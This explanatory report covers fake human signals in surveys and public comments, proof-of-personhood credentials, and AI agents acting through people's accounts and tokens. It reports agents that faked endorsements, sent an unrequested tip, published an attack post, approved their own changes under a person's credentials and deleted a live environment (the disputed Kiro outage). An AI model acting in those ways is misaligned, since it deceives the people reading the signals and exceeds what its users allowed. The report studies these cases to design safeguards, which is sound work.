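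Surveys had unreliable respondents before AI agents began answering them. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, found in 2022 that 12% of adults under 30 in an opt-in survey claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, though almost nobody is. A strange result is therefore not proof that AI agents responded, and removing every agent would still leave careless or dishonest people in the sample.

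One reply to Westwood is that an AI respondent would have to get past more than the questionnaire. Recruitment companies such as Prolific also check identity documents when people join and look for suspicious behaviour later. On well-run panels, these checks do make mass registration more expensive, but they offer less protection against a verified member who hands the survey to an agent.

Pollsters can also choose whom to invite. Pew recruits its main panel by writing to randomly selected home addresses, so an operator cannot sign up a thousand fake members. Westwood recommends controlling recruitment more tightly and asking panel companies to disclose more about how they verify people. Panels recruited this way cost more, which is a problem for students and small organisations that rely on cheap online samples. Another defence is to record how respondents work through a task, as Rmus and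 colleagues did, but this again risks flagging people who type or move a pointer in unusual ways.

### Comments on proposed rules

People have fabricated human signals in public consultations on a huge scale without using agents. New York's attorney general investigated the 2017 net neutrality comments and found 18 million fakes, which came from both sides. A campaign funded by the broadband industry accounted for about 8.5 million. The campaign had hired companies to collect supporters' consent through online promotions, but several of those companies made up the consent, using names and addresses they already held. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies themselves knew of the fraud.

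On the other side, a 19-year-old college student submitted more than 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality under invented names. He used automated software that was nothing like a modern agent. The investigation ended in 2021 and led three of the marketing companies to pay more than $4 million in penalties. The Federal Communications Commission had already voted to repeal the net neutrality rules in December 2017.

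Repetition exposed many of the fake comments. The data scientist Jeff Kao found in 2017 that about 1.3 million comments came from one template, with phrases swapped for synonyms. People also found their own names on comments they had never sent. Language models can avoid the repetition by writing each comment from scratch, but people could still discover that their names had been used.

In 2019 Max Weiss, then a student at Harvard, used GPT-2, an early language model, to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid health programme and submitted them to the federal website. They made up 55% of the 1,810 comments received. When he later asked people to tell the AI comments from human ones, they did no better than guessing. Weiss told the government what he had done and withdrew the comments, so they did not affect the decision. AI's role is clear in this case because Weiss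 documented it.

The role of AI is much less clear in a case from Southern California. The region's air quality regulator received more than 20,000 comments opposing rules intended to move households away from gas furnaces and water heaters, and in June 2025 it voted 7–5 against the rules. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in early 2026 that the comments had come through CiviClick, an advocacy platform that promotes its use of AI. When the regulator's staff contacted a small number of the named senders, at least three said they had not written the message and knew nothing about it.

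Those replies are good evidence that some comments lacked the consent of the people named on them, but three denials from a small group are too few to show how common this was. They also do not establish that AI wrote the comments. An "AI-powered" platform might use a model to compose each letter, to vary a standard text or only to choose whom to approach. Real residents and businesses also opposed the rules, so the two-vote margin does not justify concluding that the comments decided the outcome.

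The main wrong in the California case is using someone's name without permission, and it would be just as wrong if a campaign worker had typed every letter. A resident who asked an AI to improve the English in her objection still sent a genuine comment. A test for AI-written text would miss the letters typed by the campaign worker and wrongly flag the resident's comment.

### Who made the decision, and how often it happens

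The cases differ most in who decided that a false or misleading signal should be sent.

| Case | Who decided to send it | AI's part | How its origin came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI test, 2026 | The agent | Wrote and sent the endorsements | The tester's monitoring and records |
| Philadelphia tip, 2026 | The agent, within a broad task | Wrote and sent the tip | The developer's search of its logs |
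| Matplotlib post, 2026 | Probably the agent | Wrote and published the post | The agent's own disclosure |
| Change My View, 2024–25 | Researchers | Wrote comments that people checked | The researchers' disclosure |
| Idaho comments, 2019 | A student | Wrote the comments | The student's disclosure |
| Net neutrality, 2017 | Campaign contractors and a student | No agent; scripts and templates were enough | Data analysis and an official investigation |
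| Southern California, 2025 | Unknown for each comment | Not established | Checks with named senders |

The distinction affects which remedies could work. Fines, ethics rules and contracts can deter a researcher or a campaign contractor, but they affect an agent only through whoever built or runs it, and that person may not have foreseen the particular act. Tighter permissions would have stopped the Philadelphia tip regardless of the model's output, but they would not stop a campaign that deliberately configures its software to send false comments.

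None of these cases gives a rate for ordinary use. The closest figure is Mythos 5's nine runs out of 43, or 21%. If the runs had been independent, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would be about 11% to 35%, but only for that model doing that exercise with its safeguards off. The runs were not fully independent, since some agents built on what earlier ones had left behind.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts, whose results were published on 9 September. The scan found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and no others of similar severity. This is reassuring about break-ins during the company's own tests and training. But it provides little evidence about false endorsements or tips, which need no break-in, and no evidence about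 agents that customers run. Anthropic found the Philadelphia tip 19 days after publishing the result.

Known cases are also unrepresentative. In most of those in the table, the origin emerged because someone responsible kept records, confessed or had never hidden it. An operator who hides the agent's role, keeps no records and never confesses would probably not appear in any list if the agent wrote a plausible comment under a plausible name. The shortage of confirmed cases could mean that such signals are rare or that few people can recognise them.

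An agency could get a better estimate by choosing 200 comments at random and asking the people named whether they had sent them. If all 200 replied and confirmed it, the true share of unauthorised comments would probably be below 1.5% (the upper limit is roughly 3/*n* at 95% confidence). In practice, many requests would go unanswered, including any sent to invented people. The agency would also have to be sure that the replies came from the people themselves, since an agent with access to someone's email could send the confirmation too.

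## What does proof of personhood prove?

Proof of personhood is any scheme for showing that an account belongs to a real person, usually one whom the service counts only once. If such a scheme kept invented people from commenting, an agency would not need to write to commenters to find out which were real. Most schemes rely on something outside the network of accounts, such as a passport office or a person's body, and a short proof from 2002 helps explain why.

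### Why accounts cannot vouch for one another

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur studied networks of computers that can identify one another only through messages. Without a trusted authority, a computer can check whether two others are really distinct only by testing them itself or by relying on reports from computers it has already accepted.

A test has to demand something that one computer could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time an ordinary machine needs for one. But some machines are much more powerful than others. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest computer on the network can pass as ρ computers (rounded down), so 50 times the power of that computer is enough for 50 identities. The network must also test everyone at the same time, because otherwise one machine can pass repeatedly under new names.

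Vouching has similar problems. If the network admits anyone whom *q* members vouch for, an attacker who controls *q* identities can use them to vouch for any number of new ones. Even an attacker with a single weak machine can gain extra identities if members test newcomers at different times, because different groups of members may each accept the machine under a different name. If there are 1,000 honest members and each newcomer needs five of them to vouch for it, the attacker could have 200 identities.

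Douceur concluded that a network without a central authority can prevent Sybil attacks only under three conditions. All participants must have nearly equal resources, the network must test all of them at once, and it must require more vouchers than there are dishonest participants. He considered these conditions unrealistic for a large network.

Later researchers tried to identify false accounts from the pattern of relationships between accounts. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) describes systems such as SybilGuard and SybilRank, which assume that an attacker can create many accounts but persuade few honest people to trust them. The false accounts should then form a cluster with few links to everyone else. But Schoenebeck and colleagues showed that attacks at the edge of a network, where honest members also have few links, can defeat such methods.

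People are easier to count than computers in one respect, because a rich attacker can buy 50 times as much computing power as anyone else but still has one body, which can be in only one place at a time. Douceur noted that methods for establishing people's identities online generally depended on direct contact in the physical world.

### How a personhood credential works

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, proposed a way to use such contact without revealing who anyone is. Their group included DiResta and researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities. A personhood credential is a digital credential showing that its holder is a real, distinct person without saying who. It must meet two requirements:

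- An issuer gives each person at most one credential, and limits the effect of theft or transfer by making credentials expire or by checking holders again.
- Nobody can use the credential to trace its holder's activity from one service to another, even if the services and the issuer share their records.

A system could meet these requirements as follows:

1. **Enrolment.** The issuer checks that the applicant is a real person who has not already received a credential. It might ask for a tax number and record that someone has used it.
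2. **Issue.** The applicant's phone creates two matching keys. The issuer adds the public key to a list of valid keys but does not record whose it is.
3. **Storage.** The private key stays on the phone, and the issuer never sees it.
4. **Use.** When a website asks for proof, the phone shows that it holds a private key matching one of the public keys on the list, without showing which one.
5. **Counting.** The phone also sends a code specific to that website, which lets the site recognise the same credential if it returns.

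The fourth step uses a zero-knowledge proof, a way to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Farmers who share a gate sometimes link their padlocks into a chain, so that opening any one of them opens the gate. Someone who later finds the gate open knows that a keyholder opened it, but not which one. Similarly, the website can check that the phone holds one of the private keys but can't tell which, because the proof would be equally convincing with any of them.

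The code in the fifth step is called a nullifier. In a simple version, the phone computes it as

*n* = *H*(*k*, *s*)

where *k* is the secret in the credential, *s* is the name of the website and *H* is a hash function, which always gives the same result for the same inputs but is impractical to reverse. If Ben tries to open a second account on a forum, his phone produces the same *n* and the forum can refuse. On another website *s* is different, so *n* is too, and the two sites cannot tell that they have the same visitor. The zero-knowledge proof must also show that the phone computed *n* correctly, or Ben could simply make up a new code each time.

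A nullifier is better for counting people than Cloudflare's Hashed User ID, because the issuer has limited how many credentials each person can hold.

Privacy makes lost credentials harder to deal with. If Ben loses his phone and the issuer never recorded which key was his, it can't tell which one to cancel. If it gives him a new credential anyway, he may end up with two. Adler and colleagues suggest backup codes or short expiry periods, so that a lost credential soon stops working. They also note that the credential doesn't prevent other forms of tracking, such as recognising a visitor's browser.

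The scheme depends on AI being unable to pass as a person offline or break the best cryptography. Adler and colleagues thought AI could do neither in 2024. The cryptographic assumption is about particular algorithms, and issuers would have to replace any that proved weak.

In *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood*, Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues (2026) propose a way to show that someone is "reputable" as well as real and unique. They add a second type of credential, which people issue to one another to record reputation and real-world dealings. They formally define the security and privacy the whole system should provide, then construct efficient protocols that meet the definition. Linux Foundation Decentralized Trust's *Proof of Personhood in Action* describes a demonstration that uses the same two types of credential. In it, a company, university or community vouches that someone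 is a unique person within its own circle.

Requiring everyone who vouches to hold a personhood credential partly answers Douceur's objection to vouching, because an attacker then cannot invent an unlimited supply of vouchers. A group of real people could still agree to vouch falsely for one another. For Ana's software project, a credential from a colleague who has worked with Ben would also be better evidence that he is a suitable reviewer than proof that he is human would be.

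### Three ways to enrol people

The mathematics cannot correct a mistake at enrolment. If an issuer gives one person ten credentials, every website will see ten valid people.

#### Biometrics

World, formerly Worldcoin, is possibly the best-known private issuer, according to DiResta. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded it. Its Orb device scans a person's iris and converts the image into a code. If the code does not match anyone already enrolled, the person receives a World ID.

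The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* (2026) reports World's own count of nearly 18 million verified people in more than 160 countries in March 2026. The company had announced 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. Both figures count enrolments, so they do not measure how many people still control their World IDs or how often someone enrolled twice. Eighteen million is about 0.2% of the world's population, and Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that World has struggled to persuade everyday internet users to sign up.

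Biometrics are attractive because nearly everyone, including people without documents, has some feature an issuer can measure. But nobody can replace an iris if the data leaks. People also have to trust the scanner. World has published the designs of its scanner, the Orb, which helps outsiders examine them, but a person standing in front of an Orb cannot easily confirm that it has no hidden functions.

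By August 2024, authorities in several jurisdictions had investigated World, and some governments had restricted its data collection, saying it broke local law. Some of those restrictions had already ended, according to Adler and colleagues.

#### Government documents and digital wallets

An issuer can instead rely on a document that a state already limits to one per person, such as a tax number or passport. Many passports contain a chip with data that the government has digitally signed, so software can check that the passport is genuine. The software can then create a credential that does not reveal the holder's name. The holder keeps this credential in an app called a digital wallet. British Columbia already issues a similar credential, and the European Union is developing privacy-preserving wallets.

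Checking official identity documents relies on checks that governments have already made, often in person. A photograph of someone holding a driving licence is much weaker evidence, because AI can produce a realistic one. Requiring documents also excludes the roughly 850 million people who have no official identification, and it does not always limit each person to one credential, since someone with two nationalities may have two passports.

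#### Vouching and live events

A third approach relies on other people. BrightID, for example, analyses an anonymous map of who knows whom to judge whether a user is unique. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues, 2020) reviews schemes based on vouching, voting and interpretation. It observes that other identity systems depend for their legitimacy on institutions such as national ID offices, which leaves open who verifies those institutions.

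Vouching doesn't require a passport or a biometric scan, but it is better at showing that a person exists than that they hold only one credential. Someone with separate friends at work and at home might get a credential through each group. Vouching might also exclude newcomers who have no friends on the system.

Live events deal with duplicates more directly. At a "pseudonym party", people gather in person to obtain credentials, and nobody can attend two gatherings at the same time. This resembles Douceur's requirement for simultaneous tests, but relies on physical presence instead of computing power. Some developers are trying to achieve the same thing online. *How Polkadot Proof of Personhood Works* (Thiolliere, 2026) describes a mechanism, still in testing, that combines a recurring recognition game with private proofs of uniqueness.

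### Testing the credentials against the four facts

Proof of personhood addresses two of the four facts that readers infer from an approval: that the account belongs to a real person and that this person counts only once. For public comments, that would be a large improvement. The student who sent more than 7.7 million net neutrality comments under invented names could have sent only one comment per credential issuer that the agency accepted. The marketing companies that fabricated consent had people's names and addresses, but they would also have needed those people's credentials.

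A credential requirement would also have made the AISI incident harder to carry out, because the agent would have needed a second credential for the invented supporter who endorsed its code. It would have done much less to prevent the Change My View experiment, because the researchers were real people and each could have posted a false life story from one properly verified account.

*Identity Amortization* (2026) classes proof of personhood as a defence that restricts who can obtain an identity. This restriction does not control how the identity is used afterwards. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that someone could hand a verified dating account to an AI and have it deceive people. They argue that the credential would still limit the damage, because the person would have one verified profile instead of hundreds. But a dating service that prohibited such use would need other evidence to detect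 it, such as account activity at all hours.

Adler and colleagues also warn of "authentication farms". If a service lets one credential verify any number of accounts, people could verify accounts in bulk and pass them to AI systems. Limiting the number of accounts per credential prevents this, but each person could still hand over one account, and Adler and colleagues accept that it is hard to prevent people from transferring credentials.

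Even if Ana's project required a personhood credential from every reviewer, the credential would not show whether Ben or his agent had approved her change. Ben's phone computes the proof, so demanding a new one with every approval would help only if the phone required Ben to do something first.

### When real people held accounts for others

The blockchain network Idena provides the best evidence of how a scheme can count people correctly and still fail. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman (2024), in *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood*, studied its records from launch in August 2019 to a crisis in May 2022.

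Idena verified its members with timed puzzles instead of passports or iris scans. Every one to three weeks, all members logged in at the same hour and had two minutes to solve six puzzles. In each puzzle, they chose the arrangement of a set of pictures that made a story. Members who passed a series of these sessions gained a verified account, a vote and a share of the network's cryptocurrency rewards.

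The test worked as its designers intended. According to Ohlhaver and colleagues, bots did not succeed in creating accounts during the period. An unusually quick person might have kept two accounts going, or very rarely three, though this estimate is anecdotal. In Douceur's terms, the largest ρ was about three, because people differ far less in how fast they solve puzzles than computers do in power. (The result says little about current AI, which is much better at interpreting pictures.)

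Then many accounts began sending their rewards to the same address at the same time. In December 2020, an operator in Russia told Idena's team that they had found more than 500 people willing to take the tests for pay. An operator in Indonesia later turned out to have more than 1,400 paid accounts. The participants were real people who solved the puzzles themselves, but the operators held the secret keys to their accounts. Ohlhaver and colleagues call this puppeteering.

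Much of the appeal is financial. The median reward was $14 for a session of about 15 minutes. Median wages were roughly $0.72 an hour in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia, so an operator could pay participants more than they would usually earn and keep most of the reward.

The researchers examined all 31 pools that had ever held more than 100 accounts. Every pool showed signs that someone other than the participants had the keys, such as many accounts acting within moments of one another. Payments between pools suggested that some had the same operator, so the researchers grouped the 31 pools into 23 entities. In May 2022, those 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of Idena's accounts and the distribution of about 48% of its rewards. The three largest controlled about 19% of the accounts and the distribution of about 24% of the rewards.

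Transaction records cannot show what an operator and a participant agreed. Some people may have knowingly handed over their keys to avoid running the software themselves. Ohlhaver and colleagues consider this unlikely for most, because they found hardly any advertising for such services and few complaints of broken agreements. Since this inference relies on an absence of evidence, the finding that outsiders held the keys is stronger than the finding that participants did not understand the arrangement. Nikulin is a founder of Idena, and he and Berman hold its tokens. The result reflected badly on their own project, which makes it more credible, but it also supported the case for the redesign that followed.

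The difference between a puppet and a willing customer matters less to anyone counting opinions. In both cases, one operator could carry out a Sybil attack through hundreds of verified accounts, each belonging to a real person.

Idena kept the pools from taking over its votes, but only by giving up one person, one vote. From March 2021, members could openly join a pool, which then had a single vote however many accounts it contained. The table shows the position in May 2022. The figures for small pools were calculated by subtracting the other two groups from the total.

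| Type of account | Share of accounts | Share of rewards | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| On its own | 27% | 18% | 89% |
| In a small pool | about 12% | about 12% | about 9% |
| In a pool of more than 15 | 61% | 70% | 2.4% |

Idena's experience is evidence against the idea that regular checks keep a credential with its owner. Members had to prove their personhood every few weeks. Frequent checks make a stolen credential less useful, since the thief cannot pass the next one, but they do not help when the owner keeps turning up for the checks and someone else uses the account in between.

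Adler and colleagues argue that a limit of one credential per person raises the price of buying one, because the seller has no spare. But Idena's participants did not have to give up anything they valued, and some may not have known what their accounts were worth. A credential that pays nothing would attract fewer operators, but someone who wanted to swing a vote could supply the money instead. World also built its membership by offering cryptocurrency to people who had their irises scanned (Snow, 2026, *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents*).

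### What an agent's proof of a person shows

World launched AgentKit on 17 March 2026. It lets people link their World ID to an AI agent, so that the agent can show websites it is linked to a verified person. The website's operator knows the visitor is software and wants to find out whether each agent is linked to a different person.

When an agent signs a request to AgentLair, a service that sends email for agents, AgentLair looks up the agent's digital wallet in a register called AgentBook (AgentLair, 2026). The register returns an anonymous identifier for the person behind the agent. AgentLair learns that "a unique Orb-verified human authorized this agent", but not who it was. Each verified person's agents can send three emails free, after which they pay. Agents without proof pay from the first email.

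A person who creates a hundred agents therefore gets no more free emails than a person with one. World demonstrated the same limit by offering 500 hats, one per verified person. Agents found the shop, applied a discount and placed the orders, but having more agents did not entitle anyone to more hats, according to Unchained's *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans behind AI*.

The proof did not show that anyone had approved an order for the hats, even though they were called "Human in the Loop". AgentKit launched alongside x402, a payment standard that lets agents pay without a person approving each step.

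A service that receives a valid AgentKit proof can conclude that a person with a World ID linked this agent at some point, but not that the person knows what the agent is doing now. The service can also apply one limit to all of that person's agents. Like a signature, the proof stays valid even if prompt injection has misled the agent.

Privacy also depends on how people use the arrangement. If an agent shows the same wallet to two services, the services could compare records and see that they dealt with the same agent. A nullifier that differs between services is meant to prevent such comparisons.

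Each service decides how to treat agents that lack proof. Browserbase gives a paying agent a "Verified" browser if it has valid proof and a standard one if it does not. That policy is sensible for selling browser time, but a vote would need a stricter one, because counting any unverified agents would defeat the purpose of requiring proof.

### Does someone have to be accountable?

DiResta believes the growth of agents will force websites to verify that there is a "morally and legally accountable person somewhere in the chain." She does not want to ban agents, and uses them in her own work. She thinks keeping them out of human spaces is essentially impossible, but that giving up would leave the internet to bots and cynicism. She prefers a shared space where agents disclose what they are, people can trace whom they act for, and communities decide what agents may do. She argues that doing nothing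 also does harm, because it leaves ordinary people to protect themselves from fraud.

Her main example is MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh. A personhood credential would have let the hosting service suspend the operator and refuse their next agent without learning the operator's name. That is a real, if limited, form of accountability.

Adler and colleagues recognise that holding people legally liable for their agents requires identifying them, which a personhood credential alone does not do. Shambaugh, for example, could not sue someone known only by an anonymous code. DiResta wants both anonymity and accountability, but the two conflict because anonymity that protects a dissident from a government also protects an abusive operator from a court. Services can reduce the conflict by asking for legal identity only where the stakes justify it, such as for a large payment,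 and accepting an anonymous credential elsewhere.

Critics worry that even this would erode privacy. People who do not understand zero-knowledge proofs may keep quiet for fear that a credential links their speech to their name, even if it does not. A dishonest website could ask visitors to upload a passport, supposedly to renew a credential. Supporters reply that the realistic alternative may be worse, because websites that cannot stop bots may demand full identification from everyone. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits, open-source software and storing as little information as possible.

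Exclusion is a more practical danger. DiResta notes that users of Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, have reported failures that kept eligible people from receiving food rations. Fingerprints can fade with manual work, and some people have no eyes or hands to scan. Tobin South, one of Adler's co-authors, adds in MIT's *3 Questions* that enrolling in person could be frightening where travelling to the enrolment site is dangerous.

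Making the credential optional helps less than it seems to. Adler and colleagues expect that once trustworthy people verify their agents, observers will grow suspicious of unverified ones. They see this as a benefit because it puts pressure on bad actors. But they also warn that people without a credential could face the same suspicion, and that readers might dismiss their comments as disinformation. Somebody who cannot enrol would then lose credibility without breaking any rule.

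Issuers would also gain power. A hostile government could withhold credentials from its opponents. A dishonest issuer could create credentials for people who do not exist, and websites would find this hard to notice because a valid proof reveals nothing about its holder.

The main reply to the objections about exclusion and power is to have several issuers. Someone who distrusts iris scans could use a passport, and someone without a passport could ask a community to vouch for them. A refusal by any one issuer would then be less serious. South and Adler's group both favour having several issuers.

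It also weakens the count. If a website accepts *m* issuers, each of which gives a person one credential, then *N* different credentials show only that at least *N*/*m* people hold them. With five issuers, 10,000 comments could come from as few as 2,000 people. Adler and colleagues accept this because a limit of five is still far better than no limit, and for public comments they are probably right. But in code review, even two credentials per person can be too many. If Ana's project accepted credentials from two issuers and knew nothing else about its members, Ana could write a change under one credential and approve it under the other.

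## What happens to human approval when an agent holds a person's credentials?

Limiting each person to one credential would stop Ana from reviewing her own change under a second identity, but not stop an agent from approving it through Ben's account. How much the project can learn about such an approval depends largely on whether Ben gave the agent his password or an open session, a token that names only him, or a token that names both him and the agent.

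### What the service sees

An agent that uses Ben's password, or a browser where he has already logged in, can usually do anything he can, including approve changes. The service that hosts the project's code records the agent's actions as Ben's. Ben cannot withdraw the agent's access without changing his password or ending his own session.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a whitepaper from the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, explains that agents such as OpenAI's Operator click and type on websites, bypassing the permission controls that services have built for other software. It describes telling such an agent's actions from the user's as "nearly impossible". Behavioural checks can sometimes distinguish them, but the login itself does not help, and a hidden check may even let the agent through because it is using the user's familiar laptop.

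A token gives Ben more control because it can expire and can allow only certain actions. Under OAuth, the usual standard for giving software access to an account on another service, Ben approves the access on a screen. An authorisation server then issues a token. The agent presents this token with each request and never needs Ben's password.

If the token names only Ben, however, the service treats every request as his. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, calls this impersonation. The term means that the agent has Ben's rights within some defined area and is "indistinguishable" from him there. It does not imply fraud. The server that issued the token may know that software is using it, but the standard does not require anyone else to know. The limits on such a token can therefore protect Ben without showing the project who approved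 Ana's change.

The standard's alternative is delegation, in which the agent keeps an identity of its own and the service can see that it is acting for Ben. A delegation token for Ben's agent might contain:

```json
{
  "iss": "example-login",
  "aud": "example-code-host",
  "exp": 1796472000,
  "scope": "code:read comments:write",
  "sub": "ben",
  "act": { "sub": "bens-agent-27" }
}
```

The "sub" (subject) field identifies the person whose authority the token carries, and the "act" (actor) field identifies the party using it. The other fields give the issuer, the service that should accept the token, its expiry time (noon UTC on 5 December 2026, written as seconds since the start of 1970) and the permitted actions. This agent may read code and write comments, but not approve changes.

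Without its "act" field, the same token would be an impersonation token. In an example from Jones and colleagues, a program sends the authorisation server a token that identifies a person, but nothing that identifies the program itself. It receives a new token with the same subject, valid for an hour, and can then act as that person at another service. Whoever runs the authorisation server decides whether to issue a token that names both the person and the program, and that may be a company that neither Ben nor the project controls.

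| What the agent holds | Whom the service sees | Can Ben limit the agent separately? | How an approval appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's password or open session | Ben | Rarely | Ben approved |
| A token naming only Ben | Ben | Yes | Ben approved |
| A token naming Ben and the agent | Ben and the agent | Yes | The agent approved for Ben, if the service keeps both names |

The condition in the last row matters because if the code host reads both names but displays only the subject, colleagues will still see an approval from Ben. According to South, services often log an agent's request exactly like the user's own, which creates "a black hole for accountability and forensics". The word "often" here reflects the judgement of specialists in login systems rather than a measured share of log entries.

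### Two names, one person's authority

Software usually enforces separation of duties by checking that one account proposed a change and a different account approved it. Comparing accounts was a reasonable substitute for comparing people when a person used each account and made their own decisions.

An agent that has its own account and also holds a person's credentials can propose work from its own account and approve it from the person's. The accounts differ, but both actions rest on the same person's authority. The log shows a proposal from one party and an approval from a human colleague, so an auditor reading it later would reasonably conclude that someone reviewed the work, even if no one did.

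This weakness can arise even when no one intends to deceive. Ben might ask an assistant to fix small errors and, separately, to keep his list of pending reviews short. He may never have considered that, together, these instructions could lead the assistant to approve its own fixes with his credentials.

GitHub runs Copilot and knows who gave it a task, so it can count the person who asked for a change as one of the change's authors. It lacks this information when an outside agent works through someone's ordinary session.

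Tokens that name both parties would allow a better comparison. A project could accept an approval only if its token has a different subject from the proposal's token and has no "act" field. Comparing the subjects would catch a proposal and approval made under the same person's authority, even if the two accounts had different names. Checking for the "act" field would catch an agent approving on behalf of someone else.

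The rule would still miss agents that use passwords, existing sessions or impersonation tokens, because none of these produces an "act" field. Like a missing bot flag, a missing "act" field is therefore weak evidence that a person gave the approval. The comparison is reliable only if the project can refuse approvals that arrive by those routes or confirm in some other way that they came from people.

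An agent may hand part of its task to a second agent, and the standard lets the token record this by nesting one "act" field inside another. But Jones and colleagues specify that a service deciding whether to allow a request must consider only the subject and the current actor, and that earlier actors are listed just for information. If Ana's agent had passed work to a second agent that then approved her change for Ben, an auditor could later find the connection in the token's history, but a service following the standard could not use it as a reason to refuse the approval.

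### The Kiro outage

A disputed outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, shows how much can depend on the permissions an agent inherits. *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), a Financial Times article of 20 February, reported that one system used by AWS customers was down for 13 hours in mid-December 2025. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, to make certain changes. According to The Standard's summary of the article, Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The article relied on four people familiar with the matter and described at least two outages involving Amazon's own AI tools.

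Employees told the Financial Times that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave the tools the same permissions as that person. In both cases, the engineers did not need the second person's approval normally required before making changes, as The Decoder also reported.

In a published rebuttal, Amazon attributed the December interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, in one of the company's 39 geographic regions. According to Amazon, computing, storage and databases kept working, and no customer contacted the company about the interruption. Amazon argued that the misconfigured role could have caused the same problem with any developer tool, or with no tool at all.

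According to The Decoder, the company had also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". The newspaper, which reported that Amazon blamed "user error, not AI error" for the December incident, had quoted an earlier, narrower reply that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". After the December event, Amazon introduced several safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems. It said it added them because it learns from every incident, not because this one had a large effect.

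The two accounts differ sharply over the cause and the scale, but much less over permissions. The employees said the tool had the engineer's permissions, and Amazon said those permissions were too broad. If both are right, the error in setting up the engineer's role also gave Kiro too much access. Amazon's point about manual action is also fair, since a person with that role could have deleted the system by hand, and a second approver would have been just as useful in that case.

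A person who deletes a system by hand has chosen to delete it, but when an agent has the same permissions, an engineer may agree to a repair without expecting the agent to delete the system. The public accounts do not make clear what the engineer saw or agreed to in December.

This case is evidence of what happens when a tool inherits a person's permissions and no second person checks its actions. It is not an example of a false human approval in a log, because no second approval was required.

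A Financial Times follow-up in March, described in Fortune (2026), reported that Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out. According to the newspaper, internal documents linked the problems to the company's AI initiatives, but someone soon deleted that explanation. News reports of outages seldom include the name in the access log, so cases like these cannot show how often agents' actions are recorded as people's. An organisation may not know either if its logs name only the engineer.

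### Giving the agent a credential of its own

South and colleagues proposed a more complete record in January 2025, which they call authenticated delegation. It builds on OAuth and on OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "log in with" buttons. An OpenID Provider, such as Google, confirms to other services who a user is. The proposal uses three credentials:

- **A user ID token** identifies Ben. It is the same kind of token that an everyday login produces.
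- **An agent ID token** identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
- **A delegation token** authorises that agent to act for Ben. He signs it digitally, and it contains references to the other two tokens, the limits on what the agent may do and conditions such as an expiry time.

Ben logs in to the OpenID Provider, registers his agent there, and then issues the delegation token. When the agent contacts the code host, the host checks all three credentials before deciding whether to allow the request. The references in the delegation token can be hashes of the other two credentials, so the check would fail if someone attached Ben's grant to a different agent.

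The host can then verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent represents Ben and that he has permitted the kind of action it requests. This also protects Ben against forged grants, because creating one would require his signature. The delegation token can also include an address for logs, so that a service can record the agent's actions for later inspection. When two agents deal with each other, as when a hospital's agent submits a claim to an insurer's, each can check that the other represents the organisation it names.

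The description of the agent's limitations could prevent some mistakes that are more likely when the agent provides only a login. In the telemedicine example, the description would have shown that the physician's agent could not process video, and the portal could have prompted a person to review the recording.

Because the OpenID Provider handles the logins, it may be able to follow a person's agents from one service to the next. South and colleagues suggest using a different pseudonym for each service, or signed credentials that the agent can present without involving a central provider. Such credentials reveal less, but companies have less experience of renewing and cancelling them on a large scale. The proposed logins could also tire users, who may have to authorise the agent separately at every service.

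#### How precise the limits can be

Limits are easiest to enforce on resources, such as folders, databases or web addresses. The service can check each request against a list of permitted resources and refuse anything else, so even an agent misled by hidden instructions cannot open a folder that its credential does not cover.

Limits on tasks are harder to enforce. Ordinary software can apply a rule such as "Approve changes in the documentation folder", but "Approve only changes that Ben would consider routine" requires someone to judge what is routine. If the agent makes that judgement, the limit depends on the agent it was supposed to restrain.

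South and colleagues propose that people write instructions in ordinary language and that an AI model translate them into exact rules, which the person then checks. For example, a person might write that an agent may use the files for one project but not the financial folders, and the model would list the folders that seem to be covered. The researchers acknowledge that people can miss errors in the translation, particularly when the list is long. They recommend ordinary-language instructions only as a supplement to strict limits on resources. Some of these limits also depend on the outside service to enforce them.

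#### What a valid delegation leaves unproved

Suppose Ben signs a delegation that lets his agent approve changes to the documentation until Friday. On Wednesday, Ana corrects a page and the agent approves it. The signature is valid, the page is in the documentation folder, and the delegation has not expired.

The project can establish that Ben's key signed the grant and that the named agent used it within its limits. The grant is evidence of a decision Ben made before Ana had written anything, so it cannot establish that he knew about her correction or would have approved it. The project also cannot tell from the credentials whether the agent examined the page properly or whether text hidden in the page influenced its decision.

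A user's signature is also weaker evidence of approval if he signed carelessly. South and colleagues mention that a vendor could register a new agent automatically, in the background, when a user creates it. They expect the user to sign the delegation itself, which should show that he meant to grant it, but he may not have read the permissions he signed.

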